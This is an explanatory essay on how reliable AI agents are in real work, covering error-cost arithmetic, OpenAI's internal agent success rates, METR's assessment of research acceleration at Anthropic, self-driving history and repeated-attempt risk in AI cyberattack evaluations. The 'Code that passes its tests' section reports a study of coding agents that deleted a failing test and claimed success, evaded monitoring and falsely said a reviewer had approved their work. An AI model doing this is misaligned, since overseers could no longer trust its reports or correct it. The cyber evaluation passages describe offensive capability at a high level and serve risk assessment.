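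These results weaken the case for unreliable agents more than a slow or costly check does, because a company can measure the cost of a check but may not notice that reviewers have stopped doing it properly. To find out, it can plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 90 percent rather than all of them, the table shows how much better the agent has to be.

### Actions that nobody can undo

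The calculation assumes that someone can check the work before it does any harm. That is easy with a report, but by the time anyone checks an agent's work, it may have already sent a payment or deleted a database. In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan used the consequences of errors to explain why AI research tools were more useful than shopping agents. Users can reject the text a research tool produces, but they may not discover a shopping agent's mistake until it has spent their money.

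A company can restore the check by having the agent propose each action and wait for approval. Waiting for approval adds to v, and people who approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading them. When irreversible actions are too numerous to approve, the unchecked success rates apply.

The average cost of an error can also hide rare disasters. If 1 error in 1,000 costs $10 million, those disasters alone add $10,000 to the average. Experts rated roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's failures in GDPval, or about 1.8 percent of all its work, as catastrophic. These included wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. If nobody checked the work and such mistakes cost $20,000 each, they would cost $366 per task, slightly more than the expert costs. The study leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. If one such loss would bankrupt a small company, that company has good reason to demand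 a higher success rate than the average suggests.

### One weak step

The skeptics' case is stronger when an agent takes over a whole job, because one bad step can ruin the result. Kremer (1993) built an economic model of such work in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because the cold made its O-rings malfunction.

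Kremer gives each task a quality q, the share of the product's value that survives on average after a worker has done that task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5 percent chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 5 percent of its value. The product's expected value depends on all the qualities multiplied together:

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a task has ten independent steps and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 60 percent of the time. Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one.

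Suppose the $400 job consists of ten steps that each cost $40 to do by hand. An agent has a 99 percent chance of getting each of nine steps right but only a 30 percent chance on the tenth. Its average success rate per step is 92 percent, yet it completes the whole job only 27 percent of the time. If each run costs $10, a $40 check at the end catches every failure, and a person redoes every failed job, the expected cost is about $340. If a person does the weak step from the start, the agent gets all nine of its steps right 91 percent of the time. This achieves most of the possible saving by reducing the expected cost to about $124.

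Kremer also describes production in stages, where workers catch a mistake before anyone wastes more effort on the product. One of Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. Checks between steps can also help an agent. If each of the ten steps has a 95 percent success rate, the expected cost with a single $40 check at the end is about $210. Ten $4 checks, with a person redoing only the steps that failed, would reduce it to $70.

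Intermediate checks aren't always that cheap, however. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study work in which a person lets AI do several steps and checks only the last. An analyst might have AI find the data, analyze it and draft a report, then read only the report. If the check takes t minutes and the person repeats the whole chain until it succeeds, the expected time is:

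t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

In one of their examples, AI has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at the first step, 30 percent at the second and 90 percent at the third, so the whole chain succeeds about 26 percent of the time. If AI does all three steps and a person checks only the final result, which takes 4 minutes, the expected time is 15.6 minutes. Choosing the faster of person and AI for each step separately would take 35.4 minutes, mainly because the first step is slow both to do by hand and to check. The fastest arrangement therefore uses AI even for the second step, where it usually fails.

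This is a counterexample to the idea that one weak step makes automation worthless, but it requires a perfect check and independent attempts. If the 30 percent means that AI can do the second step in some jobs but never in others, the person will keep repeating chains that can't succeed. Demirer and colleagues find that the steps people give to AI tend to be next to each other, as their model predicts. This supports the idea that people combine steps to reduce checking, but it doesn't show how often the chains succeed.

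### What happens to the human steps

Automation can also improve the steps people still do. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model a worker who spends the time saved on the remaining tasks. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains that output can rise even if AI does its share slightly worse than the worker did. Suppose a worker does ten steps with a 95 percent chance of success on each, and AI takes over one. If the extra time raised the other nine to 100 percent, the AI step could fall to 60 percent without the whole job failing more often. This is the most favorable case, because extra time rarely eliminates every error.

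The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), had already argued that automation can raise wages by making some steps more reliable. The remaining human steps then become more valuable, because a failure elsewhere is less likely to waste them. Gans and Goldfarb likewise find that workers' income can rise when AI takes over part of a job.

Imas notes that automating 1 of 20 tasks still leaves the company paying someone to do the other 19, while automating the last one removes the whole wage. Companies therefore have the most to gain from replacing the last person. But that person may also be the one catching the agent's mistakes, and if nobody takes over the checking, the unchecked success rate applies to the entire job. For a $400 job with ten equally reliable steps, each step would need to succeed 99.6 percent of the time if an error cost $10,000, and 99.96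 percent if it cost $100,000.

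## Success rates in real work

OpenAI tracks how often coding agents finish the work that its researchers give them. In October 2026, agents finished 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours without anyone intervening, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) takes these figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18.

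Benchmark designers choose tasks they can score, but researchers at OpenAI ask for whatever they need next, and some of their requests may be vague or impossible. The hours given for OpenAI's tasks are also estimates, whereas METR timed people on most of its tasks. An agent could therefore do worse at OpenAI than on a benchmark without being less able.

### How OpenAI counts a success

Researchers' requests have no answer key, so in the September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are uncertain, this method reports a success rate of 50 percent, but the real rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. OpenAI changed its method before the November report, so these details may not all apply to its 46 percent figure, and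 the two reports' figures do not form a single trend.

The November figures also count as successes only the tasks that agents finished alone. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35 percent that agents finished alone made up less than half of all successes, so over 70 percent of these tasks succeeded with or without help. This estimate is rough because it combines two methods, but it suggests that many of the "failures" needed only a correction.

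Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time when writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) presents the first figure as a strength and the second as a weakness. But if a missed problem wastes an expensive training run, 79 percent may be too low for a monitor that works alone. The 25 percent rate may be good enough for code that someone will test anyway.

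### When people change what they delegate

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the rise from 23 to 46 percent doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. For example, agents that never improve might succeed at 70 percent of easy three-hour tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If 20 percent of the tasks people delegate to them are easy, their overall success rate is 22 percent. If people learn what the agents are good at and raise that share to 60 percent, the rate rises to 46 percent.

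As agents improve, people may trust them with harder work, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the improvement. OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. Sorting tasks by length partly corrects for this, but two tasks of the same length can differ widely in difficulty.

The mix has probably changed considerably because usage has grown so fast. In mid-August the median researcher used a little over $600 of agent computing a day at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports an October figure of $2,400 and a daily agent running time of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. Some of the extra spending reflects more expensive models. To measure the agents' improvement separately, OpenAI could save a sample of requests from March, restore the code from that time, and give the same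 requests to newer models.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

The curve METR fits to its benchmark results can convert OpenAI's success rates into rough time horizons. The calculation below treats every task as taking the geometric midpoint of its band, 2.8 hours for one band and 5.7 hours for the other.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
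| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, but the 80 percent horizon hardly moved. The 80 percent result is fragile because it comes from extending a curve through two points to tasks far shorter than either, and a small change in one success rate would change it considerably.

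Naam's argument relies on the same kind of gap. He cites an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 percent success (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google when he compares the companies' figures with estimates matched to the models in use. Naam also checks *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, and finds its horizons more than 110 times too long for either company. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring tasks that a program can score, since much real work is messier.

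For Google, Naam uses data the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also assessed AI research more broadly and found no significant acceleration from end to end. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

Naam lists three objections to his comparison. First, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the source of his benchmark estimates, may be the wrong measure. Second, converting its scores into hours adds another layer of estimation. Third, the two sets of hours may not be comparable, because METR bases its task lengths on people who are new to the project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who knows the code. If they do, and a newcomer would need five times as long, the 33-fold gap shrinks to less than sevenfold.

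Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI. This could explain much of the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's agents with the best models from any company, but it doesn't explain the 33-fold gap, which compares matching models. Agents at Anthropic might still do much better on real work, but Anthropic has not published success rates as detailed as OpenAI's.

The objection about impossible tasks is more serious at 80 percent success than at 50. If more than a fifth of researchers' requests were impossible, no agent could succeed 80 percent of the time at any task length. If 19 percent of the requests in each of OpenAI's bands were impossible, leaving them out would raise October's success rates to 57 and 43 percent. The implied 50 percent horizon would rise to 4 hours, and the 80 percent horizon would rise from 16 minutes to about 41. This correction is large, but far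 too small to close a 33-fold gap by itself.

Both corrections together would leave a gap of less than threefold. Nobody has published the number of impossible requests or the size of insiders' advantage over newcomers, so it is hard to say how much of Naam's gap is real. His narrower claim is better supported. He argues that a company that gets a figure of 26.7 hours from a benchmark extrapolation shouldn't expect an agent left alone with a day's work to finish it four times out of five.

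### Faster progress at Anthropic

Two weeks before OpenAI's report, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

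That interval doesn't cover every source of uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analyzed the benchmarks differently, and 1.4 when it included models from other developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower estimate with other developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

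Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos, with no other change of pace, could explain the results from public models alone. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models makes that explanation much less convincing and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

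METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speedup, although other causes probably mattered in late 2025. Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic's explanation that the information could help competitors is plausible, but Naam calls the redactions irresponsible.

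In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

METR's figures contradict Naam's less directly than they seem to, because the doubling is in scores on well-specified tasks, where he expects benchmarks to overstate AI's abilities. METR's explanation, that agents at Anthropic caused most of the doubling, does count against him, because they could hardly have done so if they were of little use in messy everyday research.

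### Large gains from agents that often fail

METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Agents can still speed up research a great deal if people can fix their failures with little effort.

Suppose a researcher can do a task by hand in three hours. Giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 15 minutes, and the agent succeeds alone 46 percent of the time. If the researcher redoes every failed task by hand, the average time is 112 minutes, which is 1.6 times as fast as doing all the work by hand. Now suppose the researcher first spends another 15 minutes correcting each failure, which rescues 40 of the 54 failures in every 100 tasks, and redoes only the rest by hand. The average falls to 48 minutes, which is 3.7 times as fast, even though the agent's unaided success rate is still 46 percent.

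Researchers can also run several agents at once. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents. Some agents run experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for, which adds to research without replacing human hours. Agents can also produce a lot of poor work. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment.

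By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude also provided some of the ratings behind the figure, so the figure is weaker evidence than a count of accepted work would be.

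Doubling the pace of AI progress probably requires a much larger increase in the pace of researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in several steps. Cotra now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each normally supplies half of it, and only the software side speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total:

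0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Better software requires both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power grows as before, making software improve three times as fast takes 9 times (3²) as much labor. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of around 12 times.

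OpenAI's success rates are harder to reconcile with a tenfold gain than with a doubling of progress. But the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, software would have to improve 1.8 times as fast, and by the same formula, that would take only about 3.2 times as much labor. This is less than the 3.7-fold gain in the example with corrections.

OpenAI's survey of 101 people also suggests a smaller gain. The median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, so the true gain could be larger. But someone who worked 12 times as fast with agents should in principle accept a far larger cut.

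Informal reports of speed are not very reliable either. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may be no better at judging how much time they save. The evidence for faster progress at Anthropic is therefore better than the evidence for a tenfold gain in labor. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration, so not every company may have seen the same effect.

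### Freelance projects and Marcus's forecast

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, tests whether AI can complete entire freelance projects. Its 240 projects come from fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as commissioned work.

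The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, met the pass standard on 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Many of the failures, such as missing pieces, files that didn't open or amateurish drawings, would have been obvious to any client. But the standard gives no credit for finishing most of a project. An agent that models a building well but supplies an unusable floor plan fails, even though a professional could finish the job in a fraction of the usual time.

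In May 2026, Marcus had a "strong intuition" that Mythos would score under 20 percent on the index, and perhaps under 10. Twenty percent is 48 projects, eight times as many as the best system had passed when the index launched, so his forecast allowed for a very large improvement. It specifies a test and a number, which makes it much easier to check than his remark that AI is not close to being fully general. Only a score for Mythos can settle it, even if a later model passes 20 percent.

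Marcus inferred that the number of jobs AI could replace entirely would stay small for now. A low score supports that inference for this kind of freelance work, but it is weaker evidence about how much work AI could save people, since they can keep the good parts of a failed project and redo the rest.

### Code that passes its tests

Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written contributions that passed the automatic tests. The agents in that study are now old, but newer evidence shows that agents sometimes pass by changing the tests, which is another reason to treat a passing test with caution.

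In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions with the research organization Transluce. In around 2 percent of them, an agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent had to update a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. It deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said the conversion was complete. Other agents evaded monitoring in about the same share of sessions, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had given its approval.

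At that rate, a developer who runs ten sessions a day would meet a serious misrepresentation about once a week. That is often enough to matter, but rare enough that the developer might stop checking for it. Such misrepresentations also complicate OpenAI's kind of measurement, because a classifier that relied on the agents' own summaries would count some failures as successes. Zhang's figure is not an acceptance rate. Most rejected code probably involves no deception, since maintainers may turn down working code because it is hard to read or doesn't suit the project. To find out how often current agents produce acceptable code, someone would have to repeat METR's study with new models.

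### Thirty years of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer the longest record of the gap between a demonstration and a dependable service. In 1995, Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues in Munich sent a Mercedes to Odense in Denmark and back, and it drove itself about 95 percent of the way. It went as far as 158 kilometers without help, but on average a person intervened every 9 kilometers. That summer, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that did 98 percent of the steering while they worked the pedals.

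Progress after that was uneven. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could drive itself across 142 miles of desert. The best one got stuck after about 7 miles. A year later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Google began its own project in 2009. Its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, which was 25 years after the road trips.

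Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving until 2022, recalls a flawless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014 that made him think the product was close. He has since argued that each "nine" of reliability, from 90 percent to 99 and then to 99.9, takes about the same work. Each nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures, so on his account failures fall exponentially as work accumulates. But each nine needn't take the same time, because a company can hire more people and test more cars.

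Records of human interventions give a rough idea of how quickly self-driving cars became more reliable. In its California tests, Google reported an intervention about every 1,200 miles in 2015, and Waymo reported one about every 11,000 miles in 2018. The 2015 figure is a little over two nines better than the Munich car's 9 kilometers 20 years earlier, and the 2018 figure adds almost another nine in three years. These figures are weak evidence because the roads were different and companies have some freedom in deciding what to report, but they suggest that the nines came faster once companies spent heavily on reliability.

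By the end of January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Kusano and colleagues, many of them Waymo employees, compared the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities and found that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. That distance is too short to show whether they also cause fewer deaths. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate a fatality rate no worse than that of human drivers, which is about one death per 92 million miles. The calculation uses the same rule of thumb as METR's figure of 300 tasks.

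This history is a better guide to agents that take irreversible actions than to agents that write code for a researcher to review, because nobody can check a car's turn before the car makes it. Before removing the driver, Waymo also made the problem easier by limiting its cars to areas it had mapped in detail and having remote staff available to advise when the software couldn't resolve a situation. Passengers in Phoenix could rely on the service years before anyone could buy a car that would drive itself everywhere.

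## When one success in many attempts is enough for harm

The main argument for judging dangerous abilities by a system's best result is that an attacker may need to succeed only once, whereas a driverless car has to get nearly every turn right. Someone trying to break into a computer can fail 99 times, then succeed and still do all the damage, provided that each attempt takes little time or money, failures have little consequence for the attacker, the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, and one success is enough.

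If n attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is pass@k with n in place of k:

chance of harm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is 1 percent, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of harm. Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed to reach a chance C:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

If each attempt has a small, independent probability p of success, an attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of at least one success, 3/p for a 95 percent chance and 4.6/p for a 99 percent chance. At a 1 percent success rate, that is about 70, 300 or 460 attempts. Halving the success rate only doubles the number of attempts needed, so an unreliable system can be almost as dangerous as a reliable one if the attacker can keep trying.

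### Software, biology and fraud

Software attacks fit the argument well. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran Mythos a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The most serious flaw it found was 27 years old and would let an outsider crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The more relevant figure is the cost of all thousand runs, which came to just under $20,000 and also produced several dozen other findings.

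Checking was easy too, because a standard tool detects this type of memory error automatically. When Anthropic sent 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, every one turned out to be real.

Anthropic ran these searches on its own machines, where failures had no consequences. On someone else's network, defenders may notice a failed attempt and stop the attacker. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that people who use exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw, may get only one attempt and so want exploits that work every time. But an attacker can practice in private first. In one test, Mythos wrote an exploit that worked almost every time for a flaw whose published exploits had worked only some of the time. So even if a model fails in most of its attempts to write an exploit, it can still produce a dependable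 one.

AI may also increase the number of attempts. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says it is highly likely that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work at a larger scale. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI similarly warned that models able to work alone for longer were paving the way for brute-force attacks.

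The idea that one success in many attempts is enough for harm applies less well to biological misuse. A model can answer the same question a thousand times at almost no cost, but a wrong answer may look just like a right one, and a user without expertise might need laboratory work to tell them apart. That work takes materials, time and skill, and even then success can be hard to confirm.

Reliability matters much more when each attempt is slow and expensive. Suppose a software attempt and a laboratory attempt each succeed 1 percent of the time. If the software attempt costs $20 and takes an hour, one success costs $2,000 on average, and an attacker can run all the attempts at once. If the laboratory attempt costs $10,000 and takes a month, one success costs $1 million on average, and a person making one attempt at a time would need an average of more than eight years. With a 20 percent success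 rate, the same person would need about five months.

A criminal doesn't need a dependable system to commit fraud, but the harm grows with the system's average success rate. If a criminal sends 100,000 messages and 1 recipient in 1,000 pays $500, the victims lose about $50,000. If better messages double the success rate, they lose about $100,000. Pass@k barely changes, because the chance of at least one victim is practically 100 percent in both cases. The expected harm is n × p × L, where n is the number of messages, p is the success rate, and L is the loss from each success.

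### When failures repeat

The formula overstates the danger to any one target if a system keeps failing in the same way. Suppose a system averages 1 percent because it succeeds half the time against one target in 50 and never against the other 49. If an attacker picks a target at random and tries it 100 times, the chance of success is about 2 percent, not the 63 percent the formula gives. After ten failures, the target is almost certainly one of the 49, so more attempts would almost certainly fail too.

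But an attacker who will accept any victim can try 100 different targets once each, which brings the chance of at least one success back to 63 percent. The tendency of failures to repeat on the same target therefore protects a particular company much better than it protects companies in general. An attacker can also make failures less likely to repeat by changing the instructions or switching to another model.

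### How testers look for dangerous abilities

Testers have to try hard to elicit what a determined attacker could get from a model, because failures after a halfhearted attempt are weak evidence. OpenAI (2026) explains that some outside cybersecurity tests use versions of its models with lowered safeguards to measure their underlying ability rather than how the public versions normally behave.

OpenAI also applies its safety framework by asking whether it can rule out a dangerous ability. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the framework, in its upcoming Astra model. This is close to a best-case standard, because a company may be unable to rule out a dangerous ability even if the model doesn't show it dependably.

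Tests of dangerous abilities differ in how many attempts they allow. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which score a single attempt. OpenAI scores its simulated networks by whether any of 16 attempts succeeds, and its hacking puzzles by pass@12, the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. Anthropic uses pass@8 for a test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that control digital money.

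A model's score can depend heavily on whether it gets one attempt or many. According to Axios, GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent that November. If these were pass@12 scores, which count a puzzle as solved when any of 12 attempts succeeds, and if the puzzles were equally hard and the attempts independent, the models would have succeeded on only about 3 and 11 percent of single attempts. The higher scores would be more relevant to someone worried about attackers who can retry, but they wouldn't be comparable with another company's single-attempt results.

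The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses different setups for different purposes. To track progress over time, it limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that the model reads or writes) per task. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that this limit and a simple agent setup understate what models can do. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon.

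AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent has to take over in many steps. Here it allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that even more would improve the results. It has reported these results during 2026:

| Reported | Model | Range | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
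| April | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Cooling Tower | none |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

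The Last Ones has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version of Mythos completed 22 steps on average. If the steps were independent and equally hard, finishing 3 times in 10 would require a 96 percent success rate on each step. Even occasional success at a long attack therefore requires considerable reliability on each step.

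On Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, the early version got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computers, so its failures were weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself. A newer version of the same model completed the range within weeks.

Ten attempts are too few to rule out danger by the best-case standard. Even if all ten fail, the true success rate could be as high as 26 percent, and at that rate an attacker who made ten more attempts would have a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so the 300 runs needed to rule out a rate above 1 percent would cost about $50,000. A government or a large AI company could easily afford that.

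### The December result

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that it took five months to build and, unlike the earlier ranges, had no deliberately planted way in. The five hours in the headline refer to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429.

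Twelve successes in 12 attempts are good evidence of a success rate above 78 percent on this network. That is more than a best-case demonstration, but the result may not carry over to other networks. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's caveats. The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and nobody responding to alerts. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one Windows protection. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If every run relied on that mistake, the 12 successes are hardly better evidence about other networks than one would be.

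AISI also noted that a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guiding it could improve the results. A skilled attacker might therefore be able to do more with the model than the test showed, though the model might do worse than it did in the test against a company with an alert security team.

The security company Irregular was somewhat more cautious about the older of the two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 100 percent on simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two models scored 52 and 51 percent at evading detection. AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, so the apparent disagreement may only be about how many defenses a target needs to count as hardened.

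### From 1 percent to 72 percent on Firefox

Commentators have summed up the advance from Opus 4.6 to Mythos as a rise in success rate from about 1 percent to 72 percent. The figures come from a test of turning crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos succeeded 181 times and got partway to an exploit 29 more times. *Section 3*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's safety report on Mythos, explains that the test had 50 categories of crash and five attempts at each. The 181 successes were therefore out of 250 attempts, or 72 percent.

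Critics argue that this comparison is misleading. The test imitated part of Firefox but left out the browser's sandbox, which limits the damage an exploit can do, and its additional defenses. Carlini and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. Nearly all of Mythos's successes also relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those bugs from the test, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4 percent of the time.

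The critics are right that the 72 percent is not the chance of breaking into an up-to-date copy of Firefox. But even Mythos's 4.4 percent is more than four times the success rate of Opus 4.6 with the two easier bugs available. Returning to the same bugs can also show skill, since an attacker needs only one way in. With five attempts per category, Mythos must have succeeded in at least 37 of the 50 categories. It was apparently good at finding the easiest bugs from many starting points.

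By the best-case standard, Opus 4.6 had already shown that it could write such exploits, because it had done so twice. With Mythos, an attacker would need fewer attempts. If attempts are independent, a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes 299 attempts at a success rate of 1 percent per attempt, 67 at 4.4 percent and 3 at 72 percent.

Later tests support the claim of a large improvement without relying on those two bugs. Cheng and colleagues report results on ExploitBench, an academic benchmark of 41 patched flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. This time the software's own sandbox was on. Mythos achieved full control of the target on 21 of the flaws, counting the best of up to six attempts at each. No other model did so even once with the standard setup.

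Another benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 fixed flaws in many kinds of software, with some security protections turned off. Mythos exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Including exploits that used a different flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36, so the size of the gap depends on the scoring. Anthropic took part in both evaluations, but academic researchers created the benchmarks, and ExploitBench's creators checked the Mythos results.

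Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a major advance in writing exploits, about 7 months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws, because companies had also started spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

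### Forecasting events too rare for a test

A company might test a model on a few thousand requests, but its users send billions every day. A dangerous answer that never appears in the test could still appear in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how often this will happen.

Their method starts by measuring the chance that each test request produces the unwanted behavior, which they call its elicitation probability. A request that the model refuses once may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. If the chances for n requests are p₁ to pₙ and the model answers each request once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

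1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The repeated-attempts formula can be extended to attempts that are not all equally likely to succeed. Most of the danger often comes from a few unusually effective requests, so Jones and colleagues forecast how effective the best request will be as the number of requests grows. They take the ten highest probabilities in the test, convert each probability p to a score of −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of how rare it is. They then extend the line to make a forecast for a larger number of requests.

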